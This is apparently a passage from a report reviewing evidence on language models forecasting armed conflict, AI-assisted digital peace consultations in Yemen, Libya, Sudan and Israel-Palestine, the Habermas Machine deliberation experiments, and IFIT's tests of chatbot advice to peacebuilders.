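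The logistic regression was not a good forecaster either. Its precision and recall in the three groups imply that it raised 256 alarms, of which 78 were correct, and missed 54 escalations. Llama raised 456 alarms, of which 110 were correct. About 70% of the regression's alarms were false, compared with 76% of Llama's, so an early-warning office would find both frustrating. In the countries with little coverage, the regression's F1 was no higher than Llama's, although the paper's abstract says the regression beat both language models in every group.

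### The same answer month after month

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with little coverage, but escalation occurred in 53 of them. GPT-4o predicted that none of the 120 cases from the heavily covered countries would escalate, and missed the five that did, four in Iran and one in Israel.

The pattern went well beyond these two groups. Llama gave the same answer for all 30 months in 18 of the 22 countries. It always answered yes for 13 of them, including Sudan, Ukraine and Israel, and always no for Belarus, Colombia, Lebanon, Mexico and Poland. It therefore missed all eight escalations in Lebanon. GPT-4o never changed its answer in 14 countries and missed all 11 escalations in Ethiopia. Analysts already know that Sudan is at war, and they can't use a forecast that is the same every month to anticipate when the war will get worse.

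News coverage explains this pattern poorly. Israel has by far the most coverage per event, yet Llama treated it just like Myanmar, which has the least. The answers seem to match a country's general reputation for violence more closely. Coverage and violence are also hard to separate in this sample, because all seven countries with little coverage have serious armed conflicts, while two of the four with heavy coverage, Belarus and Poland, do not. A better test would compare countries with similar levels of violence but different amounts of news. Nemkova acknowledges that the study shows a correlation and can't establish that a lack of training text caused the errors.

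The result for heavily covered countries also depends on only five escalations in 120 cases. GPT-4o answered "no" every time and was right in the other 115. The logistic regression predicted all five escalations, but a method that predicts only 55% of escalations in the long run would get five out of five about one time in twenty.

### What the models were not told

The bigger problem with the comparison is that only the logistic regression received data on the latest violence. The language models were given just a country's name and a date, so they had no basis for distinguishing one month in Somalia from the next unless their training data covered that month. A human expert under the same conditions might also give the same answer 30 times. Nemkova writes that the language models had all the regression's information and more, but they were not given the eleven numbers it used.

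The yes-or-no format adds to the difficulty. Nemkova trained the regression with the rare escalations given the same total weight as the common non-escalations, so in effect it predicted escalation whenever the estimated risk was above about 18%. A language model that put the risk at 25% could reasonably answer no. Asking for probabilities would have shown whether the models rated some months as riskier than others.

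In a second test, Nemkova added the number of ACLED events in each of the three preceding months to the prompt. Llama's F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252 and GPT-4o's from 0.333 to 0.168. She takes this as evidence that the models can't interpret such figures, and says the regression did far better with the same data. But the regression's inputs covered a period that began after the counts in the prompt ended. They also included death counts, whereas the prompt had only event counts, which can stay level while deaths triple.

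Part of the fall in F1 comes from the models answering yes less often. Always answering yes would score 0.333, while answering yes at random in 30% of cases would score only about 0.24. Llama answered yes in about 30% of cases and scored 0.252, little better than chance. GPT-4o did worse than chance. With the event counts, the models no longer gave the same answer every time, but their new answers were no more accurate overall.

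Event counts helped in a few places. In Myanmar, Llama's alarms fell from 30 to nine, with three correct in each case, and GPT-4o improved to three correct out of five. In DR Congo, both models missed all seven escalations. These numbers are too small to establish where event counts help, but the Myanmar result doesn't fit the idea that extra evidence is useless in the least-covered countries.

### Giving the models more evidence

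*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) later tested the same two models with much more information. Each prompt included 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators and the scores of two machine-learning models. GPT-4o and Llama had to predict whether deaths in the next 14 days would exceed 130% of the two-week baseline, in 310 cases from Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine. GPT-4o correctly predicted one of the 65 escalations, for an F1 of 0.028. Llama's F1 was 0.278.

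The models then had to name the main reason for their uncertainty, such as conflicting sources, and follow an instruction matched to it, such as comparing the sources one by one. This raised Llama's F1 to 0.379 and GPT-4o's to 0.328. Always answering yes would have scored 0.347 on these cases, so much of the gain could have come from predicting escalation more often. When Nemkova and Indukuri assigned the reasons at random, Llama still scored 0.338 and GPT-4o scored slightly higher than with the matched instructions. The method brought no clear gain in 12 other countries.

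In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 to predict the next month's trend and death toll in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran. They also tested retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. With retrieval, the models also received summaries of recent news and weekly death counts for the past 12 weeks. They conclude that retrieval consistently helped GPT-4.

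Their tables don't support this. The largest improvement was in Israel, where GPT-4's average error fell from 218 deaths to 94 with retrieval. But every figure for GPT-4 with retrieval is identical to the figure for Llama 2 without it, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error. The text also reports an improvement for Ethiopia, but the table gives the same results with and without retrieval. In Iran, the average error fell from 176 deaths to 97, but the share of correct trend labels also fell, from 47% to 34%. In Sudan and Somalia, the errors in the forecast death toll grew slightly.

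### How far newer systems have come

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B both date from 2024, and forecasting with language models has improved a lot since then. The main public comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ranks AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. One of its measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. According to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a model released in October 2024 scored 0.117, and the best model a year later scored 0.102.

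The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters by July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for recent information. It then filters that information and combines the forecasts of several models, which is very different from giving one model a country name and a date.

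The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the ranking relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* criticises this, and adds that AI developers now know where many of the questions come from. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts, but its points are fair. A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions. In spring 2025, professional forecasters led a team of the best AI systems by about 20 points per question. By summer 2026, the lead was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

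These results make it hard to defend a general claim that language models can't forecast, but they are much weaker evidence about forecasting war. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from ACLED, but the overall ranking combines them with questions about share prices, economic statistics and prediction-market topics.

Officials also ask questions that tournaments rarely include, such as whether fighting would spread if peacekeepers left. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions like this one as a remaining challenge.

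Fine-tuning, or training a model further on material from one field, might help with conflict in particular. It appeared to help greatly with classification in Nigeria and Cameroon, but in that task the answer was in the text. None of Nemkova's three studies tried it for forecasting. Some ForecastBench entrants use models they trained themselves, but always as part of a larger system, so their scores don't show how much the training contributed.

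### Five newer models during the war with Iran

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested newer models on an actual war. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. For each question, they gave five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B) up to about 120,000 tokens of news, roughly the length of a book, and asked for a probability.

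On 27 February, the day before the war, the models gave a 75% to 90% chance of American strikes on Iran. Unlike VIEWS, a language model can use news reports of troop movements and ultimatums. This is an advantage, but the press was already full of predictions of war, so the result is little evidence of how well the models would forecast a conflict that few journalists are covering.

The probabilities were sometimes inconsistent. GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance of strikes but, when asked separately, a 60% chance that Washington could prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action. The second question is loosely worded, but the two answers are still hard to reconcile. Officials who asked only one of the questions would get very different impressions depending on which one they chose.

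The models scored better on energy and trade than on alliances and political decisions. Their worst result was an average probability of 82% that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, which it had not done by the study's cutoff. A government that believed the forecast might have started preparing for a nuclear crisis.

Li and colleagues chose a war that began after the models were trained so that the models wouldn't already know the outcome. But later information seems to have reached them through the news articles. When asked after the first American and Israeli strikes whether Iran would retaliate, Claude gave a probability of 95%. Its answer listed Iranian missile attacks on American bases in five countries as having already happened. It also named Iran's new supreme leader, who was appointed several days later, on 3 March, according to the study's timeline.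 News sites often update an article without changing its original date, which could explain the error. Any test of retrieval on past events can have this problem, which makes the models look better at forecasting than they are.

### Can users trust the stated probabilities?

The average score in the war study was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Li and colleagues call it "calibration consistency", but it rewards overconfidence and doesn't measure calibration. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who answers 70% can expect to score 0.58, while one who answers 100% can expect 0.70. With the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected result by giving the probability they believe. The study also doesn't compare the models with human forecasters or a simple rule.

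In Nemkova and Indukuri's test, Llama's stated confidence was almost useless for predicting escalation. They rescaled it to match how often escalations occurred, which removes any general tendency to be too confident or too cautious. After rescaling, the basic forecast had a Brier score of 0.166, the same as always stating the 21% base rate. None of the reflection methods improved the score by more than 0.001.

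Researchers have tested newer models mainly on subjects other than conflict. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from a prediction market and found every model overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, and 39.5 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, so longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better calibration. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in seven models' probabilities for football results. The models were right 73% of the time when their confidence was highest and 50% when it was lowest.

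Football may be an easy case because models can learn from thousands of similar matches, each with one of three results, whereas new wars are rare and differ greatly from one another. There appears to be no published calibration test of late-2026 models on a large set of conflict questions, so an official who gets an answer of 80% from a current chatbot has no record of how often such warnings come true.

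## Digital consultations in Yemen, Libya and Sudan

Mediators need to know what people outside the negotiating room want and what they would refuse to accept. A conventional survey usually takes weeks, and a meeting can include only a few people. In 2020 the UN began to use digital consultations in peace talks. In these consultations, hundreds of people answer a mediator's questions online and react to each other's answers. The first consultations used statistical software. Language models came later, mostly to summarise and translate, so the early consultations are no evidence of how well the models do these tasks.

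### How answers become percentages

In Yemen and Libya the UN used Remesh, a commercial platform. Bilich, Masood and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Peace via Inclusivity*, a paper by Remesh and UN staff first presented in 2019, describe what happens with each question:

1. The mediator's team sends everyone an open question.
2. Participants answer in their own words. They then see some of the other answers and say whether they agree with them, or which of two they prefer.
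3. The software predicts how people would have voted on the answers they didn't see, and estimates the share of the group that agrees with each answer.
4. The team reviews the results and decides what to ask next.

Most of the votes behind the percentages are predictions. If 500 people each write one answer, there are 250,000 possible pairs of a person and an answer. If each person judges 15 answers, the participants supply only 7,500 of those votes. The software predicts the rest by matrix completion, a statistical method that looks for patterns in who agrees with what, similar to the methods behind film recommendations.

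Bilich and colleagues tested vote prediction on about 110 crowdworkers, who answered questions about topics such as their free time. With around 15 judgements per person, the model correctly predicted 70% to 80% of the votes it hadn't seen. Its estimates for the whole group had a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, because errors about individuals partly cancel out. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that the participants differ from the rest of the country. People with unusual views are probably also the hardest to predict, and questions about topics like free time don't test this well.

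Remesh can then compare groups that participants say they belong to, such as women or people from one region. Pol.is, an open-source platform, instead clusters people who vote alike and shows which statements have support in several clusters.

None of these steps needs a language model. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) reports that language models analysed the answers from Yemen and Libya, but the method that Bilich and colleagues describe doesn't use any. Remesh may have added other text tools by then.

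### Yemen, June 2020

The office of the UN special envoy for Yemen (OSESGY) held its two-day consultation in June 2020. According to OSESGY's *UN Special Envoy’s office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (2020), over 500 Yemenis took part in three hours of live discussion. InsuranceNewsNet's *Concerns and hopes of Yemenis at heart of UN plans*, a reposted statement from the envoy's side, puts the number at over 650. Yemeni and international organisations helped choose the participants, most of whom worked for civil society groups. Nearly 60% were under 41, about a third were women, and 57% lived in Yemen, mainly in Sana'a, Aden and Taiz.

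The questions covered a nationwide ceasefire, the political process, and humanitarian and economic measures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among participants, 99% considered it important and urgent to pay civil servants' salaries, and 95% thought the country needed a ceasefire to fight the virus. Such near-unanimous answers don't help a mediator much, because the parties still have to settle who pays the salaries and with what money. The finding that 76% ranked salaries above every other proposed measure was more useful, because ranking made participants choose between the measures.

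Open answers distinguish this method from a poll, but some participants had trouble giving them. In OSESGY's *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, Muna Luqman, founder of the organisation Food4Humanity, praised the consultation but said she had missed most of the open questions because they moved on too quickly. Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, had to keep refreshing the page because of slow internet.

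The envoy, Martin Griffiths, promised that such consultations would inform his proposals. Neither of his office's accounts mentions a proposal that changed as a result. Luqman said that salaries were still unpaid and that people didn't feel anybody was listening. Asking people what they want can raise expectations that a mediator has no power to meet.

### Libya, 2020 and 2021

On 16 October 2020, the United Nations Support Mission in Libya (UNSMIL) consulted roughly 1,000 Libyans aged 18 to 30, some living abroad, on security, the economy and politics. Most wanted elections as soon as possible, and the vast majority agreed that the conflict had no military solution. They most often answered "war" when asked what would happen if current efforts failed.

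The results could reach the Libyan Political Dialogue Forum, the UN-run talks on a transitional government, through a Youth Track of 40 people that UNSMIL convened two days later. UNSMIL's head, Stephanie Williams, said that the group's recommendations would go on the forum's agenda.

Williams questioned another 1,000 Libyans in January 2021, just after a committee of the forum met in Geneva. According to UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021), over 70% considered the committee's results positive, 76% wanted elections on 24 December 2021, and 69% wanted a unified interim government until then. Arab News' *Libyan election hopefuls told they hold nation’s future in their hands* (2021) reports that she cited the exercise before the next round of talks.

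*Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025) adds that Williams took the findings to the negotiating parties and the Security Council, and that the UN published them partly to put pressure on the talks. Wählisch has worked on such dialogues at the UN, and Kufus at the Finnish peace organisation CMI. They give no example of a party changing its position because of the findings.

The participants also largely endorsed a plan that the UN was already pursuing. UNSMIL wrote the questions and invited the public, and people who trust the UN were probably more likely to join. The published results were UNSMIL's own summary, as Zaptia (2021) noted in the Libya Herald article *Libyans fear obstructive status quo, want elections, end of transition*. Libya did not hold the elections planned for December 2021.

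### Sudan and the Tagadom process

The Sudanese effort was the largest of the three and has the least public documentation. Tagadom was a coalition of Sudanese civilian groups opposed to the war that began in 2023. The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* reports that over 6,500 people, including Sudanese living abroad, helped shape Tagadom's dialogue through Pol.is and a tool called Mersal. The figure comes from a talk by Allan Cheboi of Build Up, which developed Mersal. The university's account doesn't list the questions, give separate figures for the two tools or mention any effect on negotiations.

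Slachmuijlder (2025) writes in *AI: Hope or Hazard for Peace?* that Mersal works mainly through automated WhatsApp conversations and that a Sudanese steering committee guides it. It is unclear whether a language model or a fixed script runs the conversations. WhatsApp works on weak connections, and people can reply when they have time, which should help with the problems that Luqman and Baider described. But a sample of 6,500 volunteers can still be less representative than a random sample of 1,000 people.

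CMI ran separate Remesh dialogues in Sudan in 2023, first with women's groups and later with young people and the neighbourhood resistance committees. CMI's *Artificial Intelligence and Peacemaking* (2024) describes Remesh as having built-in AI analysis by then.

### When a language model writes the summary

In a more recent dialogue in Yemen, CMI let people answer by WhatsApp voice message and used Talk to the City, a tool built on a language model, to analyse the answers. CMI's *Amplifying youth voices in conflict zones* (2025) credits AI tools with improving participation there.

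A project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders is documented much more fully in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025). More than 100 peacebuilders took part between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues on Remesh, then a joint one. The software identified answers with support in every group, and GPT-4 models then extracted the distinct ideas and drafted short statements in the participants' own vocabulary. Native speakers and representatives of each side reviewed the drafts, and everyone voted on the final versions.

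The main score for a statement *s* was the lowest level of agreement in any group:

score(*s*) = min over groups *G* of (share of *G* that agrees with *s*)

If 80 Israelis and 40 Palestinians vote, and 95% of the Israelis but only 40% of the Palestinians agree, then 77% of all voters agree, which looks like consensus. The score is 40%, the lower of the two groups' rates, so the larger group can't outvote the smaller one.

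| Final statement (shortened) | Lowest agreement in any group |
|---|---|
| Both peoples have a right to self-determination | 96% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| End the occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

Konya and colleagues estimate that the models did in a few hours what can take months of negotiation over wording. The final vote is a good check on the drafts because it shows whether people accept what a model has written on their behalf. It can't restore an idea that the model left out, because people vote only on what is in the drafts.

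All the participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered, so the percentages don't describe Israelis and Palestinians in general. Konya and colleagues also warn that selecting for agreement favours bland statements. Almost anyone can support recognising both sides' trauma, but negotiators of a peace agreement have to settle where a border runs.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiments on this kind of drafting took place in Britain. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in studies with 5,734 people.

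Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated these predicted rankings as votes and returned the winning statements. Members then ranked the winning statements themselves and criticised the favourite, and the system wrote a revised version.

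To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The others chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants' endorsement of them was still stronger when the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

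In three further groups of participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. Opinions within groups also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people only read each other's views. The team found similar results in a sample chosen to represent the British population.

The human mediators in this comparison were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the system can beat a professional. It also doesn't apply to a mediator who pastes opinions into a chatbot. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simulated vote contributed most to the statements' popularity. The small model, trained on people's real choices, predicted the rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model.

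Other critics object to the goal of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues that this goal may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation, and Palomo Hernández, who points out that choosing what to maximise is already a political decision. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* stresses the relationships that people form by talking, but participants in the Habermas Machine studies never spoke to each other.

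These studies are weak evidence about parties to a war. The researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, but a mediator has to deal with such questions. British volunteers lost nothing by endorsing a compromise on the voting age, whereas a commander who endorses one on disarmament may lose his position or his life. Delegates also follow instructions from people outside the talks and have good reason to misstate what they would accept. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the system assumes sincere answers, and it does not establish whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real. A statement can also be popular because it is vague, and vagueness would be a flaw in a ceasefire agreement.

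### People who are offline or afraid

A digital consultation leaves out people with no phone, electricity or signal, who may be the ones closest to the fighting. Wählisch and Kufus cite figures from Colombia, where about two-thirds of people in urban areas had steady internet access at the end of 2020, compared with less than a quarter in rural areas. CMI (2026) also lists weak digital skills and surveillance as barriers.

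Practitioners have several responses to unequal internet access. UN staff studied internet access and likely reach before each dialogue. CMI has worked with a company to send participants phone credit, and some tools store answers offline until a connection returns. Konya and colleagues suggest holding the discussion online but taking the final vote by phone and in person, with a properly drawn sample. This idea seems the most promising, because it would show how far the online group's views differ from everyone else's. Wählisch and Kufus give no figures for how many more people any of the other measures reached.

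Digital consultations mainly address participants' fear by keeping them anonymous. Baider thought anonymity had let Yemenis talk freely, but he was among those who had felt safe enough to join, and the results leave out people who stayed away out of fear.

### Organised groups

A militia or political party can try to influence a consultation by telling its supporters to join, without planting false stories in the news. Bilich and colleagues name malicious participants as a risk and recommend checking who takes part.

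In Yemen, partner organisations helped choose whom to invite, which made it difficult to flood the consultation with participants but favoured people those organisations already knew. Libya's open call could reach people outside such networks, including coordinated groups. Anonymity makes flooding a greater risk, because organisers can't easily tell whether someone has joined twice.

Scoring a statement by the lowest agreement in any group stops a larger group from outvoting a smaller one, but it also lets impostors in a small group block the statement. Suppose that 18 of a group's 20 members support a statement, giving 90% agreement. If 15 impostors claim to belong to the group and vote against it, agreement falls to 51% and the statement probably fails. The method therefore depends on reliable checks of who belongs to each group. None of the accounts of the Yemeni, Libyan and Sudanese consultations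 reports a test of the safeguards against deliberate manipulation.

### Minority demands that disappear

Ranking answers by overall agreement can hide a demand that matters greatly to a minority. If 30% of participants are women, and all the women but only 10% of the men support a demand, it scores 37% and ranks far down the list. Reporting women's results separately would show that they all support it.

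Omissions are harder to notice when a language model writes the summary, because the text reads fluently whatever it leaves out. Tessler and colleagues found in 2024 that the Habermas Machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion, and the 2026 paper adds that revisions after criticism gave the minority more than its share. These results are encouraging, but they come from groups of about five, where anyone can check the statement against four other opinions. The 2026 paper warns that a summary of 1,000 opinions could be bland or include opinions that nobody expressed.

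It proposes summarising in stages, first for each of 100 tables of ten people, then for each of ten clusters of ten tables, then for the whole group. People could check the summary at each stage, but the demands of a scattered minority could be lost at the first. If 100 of the 1,000 participants are displaced people and organisers spread them evenly, each table has one. If they all make the same demand and every table leaves it out as one person's concern, it never reaches the second stage, even though 100 people made it. Organisers could avoid this by giving displaced people some tables of their own, or by keeping a list of the demands that each summary left out.

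### Dialects

People in Yemen, Libya and Sudan speak varieties of Arabic that differ from the standard written language, and language tools have handled these poorly. In one UNSMIL workshop, young Libyans asked social media companies for AI models that understand their dialect well enough to detect hate speech. In a consultation, a model that misunderstands an idiom could report a conditional offer as a refusal.

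UN staff worked with Arabic language specialists on Lisan, a collection of texts in Yemeni, Sudanese, Iraqi and Libyan Arabic for training such tools. Wählisch and Kufus think that newer commercial models, such as Mistral's Saba, are making this kind of work less necessary. They don't report testing Saba on answers from a consultation.

In a small test by Konya and colleagues, native speakers of Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic compared sets of statements without knowing how the model had produced them. They always preferred the versions made with instructions and examples in their own language. An office that writes its instructions in English may therefore get worse summaries of Arabic answers without realising it. In the live joint dialogue, participants voted on machine translations that nobody had checked, so some may have rejected a translation error rather than an opinion.

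### Data that could expose participants

If records of a digital consultation leaked, participants could be killed for what they said about a militia. Wählisch and Kufus cite research from Myanmar, where cyber units linked to the military infiltrated activists' online forums and used participants' data to retaliate. In ICIP's *Peace in the digital age*, Williams describes how online hate and foreign interference during Libya's talks endangered women peacebuilders, including herself.

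Wählisch and Kufus say that organisers of their own dialogues collected only general facts about participants and stored no phone numbers or internet addresses. This is harder to do on WhatsApp, because messages arrive from a phone number and a voice message can identify the speaker even after someone deletes the number. Voice messages are the easiest way for people with weak connections or little schooling to take part, but they may also expose them most.

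General facts can identify people too, since a town may have only one woman over 60 who works for a women's organisation. Konya and colleagues limited the personal details they collected and published no separate results for each side, partly so that nobody could use them to stir up division. But separate results are the best way to spot a minority's demands. A mediator can show them privately to the negotiators and publish only the totals, or merge small groups until no answer can be traced to one person. Some participants want their names attached, as a kind of testimony, and organisers can offer this choice if they explain who might read the record later.

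## Chatbots as advisers and mediators under test

Local activists, civic leaders and peacebuilders already ask chatbots for advice where expert mediators are scarce, according to the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), an organisation that works on negotiation in fragile states. Unlike the people in the conflicts in Yemen, Libya and Sudan, they have no mediator's team between them and the software. IFIT has published three tests of such advice since July 2025, and no chatbot has passed without extra instructions. Other researchers have let language models mediate whole disputes, with other language models playing the parties.

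### How IFIT scored the advice

In *AI on the Frontline*, Bussemaker and Freeman (2025) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat on three scenarios, which IFIT wrote with experts on each country. In the first, the user is a Jesuit priest in Michoacán, Mexico, who wants to open a quiet dialogue with a local drug cartel. In the second, the user is a teacher in Darfur, Sudan, who belongs to a resistance committee and opposes both armed sides in the war. In the third, the user leads a Kurdish women's organisation in Aleppo, Syria, and fears for her neighbours' safety and rights under the new government.

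Each chatbot gave one answer per scenario, for 18 answers in all. Five IFIT staff members scored them without knowing which chatbot wrote each one, and five more checked the answers with mixed or borderline scores. An answer could get a "strong yes" (10 points), a "yes" (5), a "no" (0) or a "strong no" (−5) on each of ten dimensions, so totals can range from −50 to 100. IFIT treats 50, the total for a "yes" on every dimension, as the pass mark.

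| What reviewers looked for | Average, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Checks the facts of the conflict before advising, for example by asking questions | 0.2 |
| Checks who the user is and what they want | 0.1 |
| Puts results before ideology, for example by separating essential aims from desirable ones | 3.3 |
| Considers alternatives to negotiation | 2.7 |
| Acknowledges trade-offs | 1.3 |
| Discloses the risks of its own suggestions | 2.2 |
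| Recommends seeing the conflict from others' perspectives | 4.3 |
| Puts local leadership and knowledge first | 5.7 |
| Recommends supporting measures, such as winning over people outside the talks | 5.2 |
| Addresses the order of steps | 1.9 |

The chatbots were fairly good at recommending measures that sound like peacebuilding, but they almost never asked a question first. In their written comments, Bussemaker and Freeman credit ChatGPT with a "unique strength" in asking clarifying questions, but it scored 0.4 and 0.0 on the first two dimensions.

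### The answer to a teacher in Darfur

The teacher in the Sudanese scenario has experience as a protester but not as a negotiator. The teacher wants a civilian government, justice for Darfuris and a quick end to the war, and asks how the committee can pursue these aims without putting civilians in more danger. Keeping people safe and stopping the ethnic cleansing come first.

DeepSeek's answer scored 16.4, the lowest of the six. It recommended strikes and sit-ins, disrupting the army's supply lines and causing fuel shortages for the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting the army. It also suggested using the committee's network to find mid-ranking officers who might defect, and negotiating with them discreetly.

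The answer included no questions about which armed group controlled the teacher's town, whether the committee could still meet safely, or whether any of its members had ever spoken to an officer. It also lacked warnings that fighters who run out of fuel might take revenge on the nearest village, and that an officer caught discussing defection could be killed along with the person who approached him. It did include advice against a central leadership, which the armed groups could target, and against arming civilians. But the user's top priority was safety, so the missing warnings mattered more than anything the answer included.

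ChatGPT made similar suggestions, including blockades and disrupting gold routes. Unlike DeepSeek, it added that where an attack was imminent, as in the city of El Fasher, the committee should stop organising and focus on shelter and evacuation. This is probably the most useful advice in either answer, yet ChatGPT scored only 17.9.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

IFIT repeated the test a year later with the same three scenarios and the same six brands of chatbot, and reported the new totals in *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026).

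| | July 2025 | August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 | +22.2 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 | +19.7 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 | +9.4 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 | +10.9 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 | −7.2 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 | +6.9 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 | +10.4 |

The 2025 and 2026 scores are comparable only if the scale stayed the same, which it seems to have done. IFIT's website describes the 2025 scale as running from 0 to 10 for each dimension, but reviewers must have given negative scores, because ChatGPT averaged −1.2 for disclosing risks. The 2026 announcement refers to the same ten dimensions and pass mark of 50, but omits the point values, the chatbot versions and who did the scoring. If the reviewers changed, some of the difference in scores could come from stricter or more lenient marking.

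The overall rise is more convincing than any single chatbot's result, since five of the six scored higher than before. Gemini's fall is much weaker evidence that its advice got worse. Each total is an average of three scenarios, so one answer that scored 22 points lower than before would account for the whole drop.

### One added paragraph

Two weeks after publishing the first study, IFIT reported that users could raise the scores themselves. Bussemaker and Freeman (2025), in *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities*, added a paragraph of instructions before two of the scenarios. The instructions covered all ten dimensions. Among other things, they told the chatbot to check the facts and the user's goals, offer options for different circumstances, disclose the risks of every suggestion and finish with clarifying questions.

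The average rose from 26.8 to 44.1, a gain of 17.3 points. But the earlier average includes the Sudanese scenario, which had the lowest scores and was not in the second test. On the two scenarios used in both tests, the gain was 14.6 points. The Mexican scenario was also switched to Spanish for the second test, so its results reflect the change of language as well as the paragraph.

| Change with the added paragraph | Mexico | Syria |
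|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +25.7 | +36.3 |
| Claude | +2.9 | +11.5 |
| DeepSeek | +1.9 | +47.5 |
| Gemini | +11.4 | +2.8 |
| Grok | +20.6 | −16.4 |
| Mistral | −5.0 | +36.4 |
| Average | +9.6 | +19.7 |

IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports passing scores of 59.7 for ChatGPT and 50.3 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's pass is doubtful because its two answers scored 28.2 and 66.1, which average 47.1. The study doesn't explain why this average differs from the reported 50.3.

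Scores rose most for checking the facts, from 0.2 to 4.6, and for disclosing risks, from 2.2 to 5.8. The paragraph also stressed these two points most. IFIT based the paragraph on its scoring dimensions, so in effect it told the chatbots what the reviewers would look for. The higher scores show that chatbots can follow such instructions at least some of the time, but they are weaker evidence that following the new advice would make a priest or a teacher safer.

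Still, adding the paragraph takes almost no effort, and a warning is just as useful when the user has asked for it. If the 2026 test used the original prompts, as the announcement implies, a year of development raised the average score less than adding the paragraph did.

### Weaknesses of the test

IFIT wrote the scenarios, the dimensions and the added paragraph, and its own staff did the scoring. Other mediators might have chosen different dimensions or weighted some more heavily. In IFIT's scoring, disclosing a risk that could get the user killed counts for no more than recommending a sensible order of steps.

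None of the ten dimensions covers whether an answer's facts are right or its advice is sound. The priest in Michoacán asked whether to tell any state bodies about his contacts with the cartel. DeepSeek's answer included a warning that officials might leak the information and advice to limit any contact to bodies such as federal human rights commissions, not local police. Claude's answer included a suggestion to consider briefing sympathetic local officials about his general efforts, without operational details. According to Grok's answer, collusion between officials and cartels is well documented in Michoacán, which makes Claude's suggestion look dangerous. Yet Claude's answer scored higher (29.1) than DeepSeek's (26.3).

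Length probably affected the scores as well, because a long answer has more room to cover ten different subjects. All three users had asked the chatbots to be concise. In 2025 Gemini and Grok always gave the longest answers and finished first and second, while Claude and DeepSeek gave the shortest and finished last.

Scoring only the first answer creates a worse problem, because it penalises the behaviour IFIT most wants. A chatbot that replied only with good questions could earn 20 points on the first two dimensions but little or nothing on the other eight. In the second test, Claude, answering the priest, and Gemini, answering the Kurdish leader, held back advice until they had more information, and Bussemaker and Freeman acknowledge that both lost points for it. A real user would have replied and then received the advice. IFIT stopped at one answer because longer chats would go in different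 directions and be hard to compare, but giving the user a fixed set of facts to reveal when asked would have solved most of that problem.

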